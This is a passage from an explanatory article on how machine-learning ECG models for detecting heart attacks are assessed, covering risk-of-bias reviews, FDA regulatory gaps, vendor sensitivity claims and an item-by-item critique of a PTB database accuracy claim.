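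Many published models do badly on such assessments. In 2021 Andaur Navarro and colleagues applied the original PROBAST to 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models across medicine. They rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias, most often because of the statistical analysis. More than half of the models had too few patients with the outcome for the number of predictors. In ECG research, most infarction studies lack external validation.

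A high risk of bias means that the study's design could have produced the result even if the model were worse than it appears, though the result may still be correct. For a PTB study, the healthy volunteers alone might justify that rating, because PROBAST+AI also covers whether the participants suit the question. Many papers focus on how the data are split, which does not address this problem.

### What the rules leave open

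Regulators have good reason not to set a minimum accuracy. A program that finds 68% of people with an unsuspected heart condition may be valuable, but one that finds 68% of heart attacks would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to send home. A single threshold would either block the first or allow the second. A fixed sample size would likewise suit some uses and not others.

This flexibility means that much depends on judgment. A company proposes its own performance goal and argues that it is adequate, and the FDA's reviewers decide whether they agree. Words such as "sufficient" and "representative" are loose enough to allow tests like Viz.ai's, which used three hospitals in one area of Massachusetts. Outsiders can assess those judgments only when the FDA publishes the test in as much detail as it did for Viz.ai.

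The special controls also do not require a company to show that patients benefit. In the usability study for Viz HCM, all 16 clinicians understood that a flag was not a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the flag during the session. That is useful evidence about the interface, but people in a test session know they are being watched. Yesil (2026), in *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks*, warns that emergency departments already receive too many alerts, and that clinicians will ignore Queen of Hearts if it raises too many false alarms. The software's sensitivity would then overstate the share of heart attacks it helps clinicians treat.

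The developer, Powerful Medical, is much more optimistic, saying its platform identifies heart attacks up to three hours earlier than current care and with twice the sensitivity. Whether the sensitivity is doubled depends on what "current care" means. In the earlier international test, the model's sensitivity was about 2.5 times that of the ST-elevation criteria, but in the US registry it was only 1.3 times that of standard triage. Regulatory rules that require a company to report sensitivity do not specify which comparison it should use in its publicity.

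### The PTB claim item by item

The table applies these demands to Gupta and colleagues' patient-wise accuracy of 97.83%.

| Demand | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients in training and test sets | Met | The paper describes the split as patient-wise |
| Data and code available for checking | Met | Both are public |
| Clear reference standard | Partly met | The reason for admission gives one label per person, whatever the date of the recording |
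| Test patients like those in intended use | Unmet | The controls are healthy volunteers, and many infarctions were more than a week old |
| At least three sites that supplied no training data | Unmet | All the patients came from one Berlin clinic |
| Enough cases overall and in subgroups | Unmet | Each test set held about 20 people, and the database has only 52 controls |
| Confidence interval for new patients | Unmet | The SD of 0.56 points describes ten trials on the same patients |
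| Justified performance goal | Unmet | The goal was "cardiologist-level", but no cardiologist took part |
| Suitable for ordinary hospital equipment | Unmet | The network needs lead Vz, which a standard ECG lacks |
| Leads chosen without using test scores | Unreported | The paper does not say which data guided the choice |
| Every trial included in the average | Unreported | The team had left out low-scoring trials in its record-wise experiment |
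| User testing and monitoring after release | Not applicable | The network was a research project and not a product |

Not every "unmet" is a fault in the paper. Gupta and colleagues were not seeking a regulator's permission, and the current checklists appeared several years after their work. However, the 2015 versions of TRIPOD and STARD already covered sample size and confidence intervals, and calling the network "cardiologist-level" invites readers to judge it by clinical standards.

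Some of the gaps would take little work to close. The two unreported items might be in the public code. The team could rerun the network with a pre-planned analysis, publish a report like the example described earlier, and retrain the network without Vz. Cardiologists could read the same PTB recordings. To meet the requirements for sites, patient numbers and intended use, researchers would have to collect ECGs at other hospitals from people whom doctors suspect of having a heart attack.
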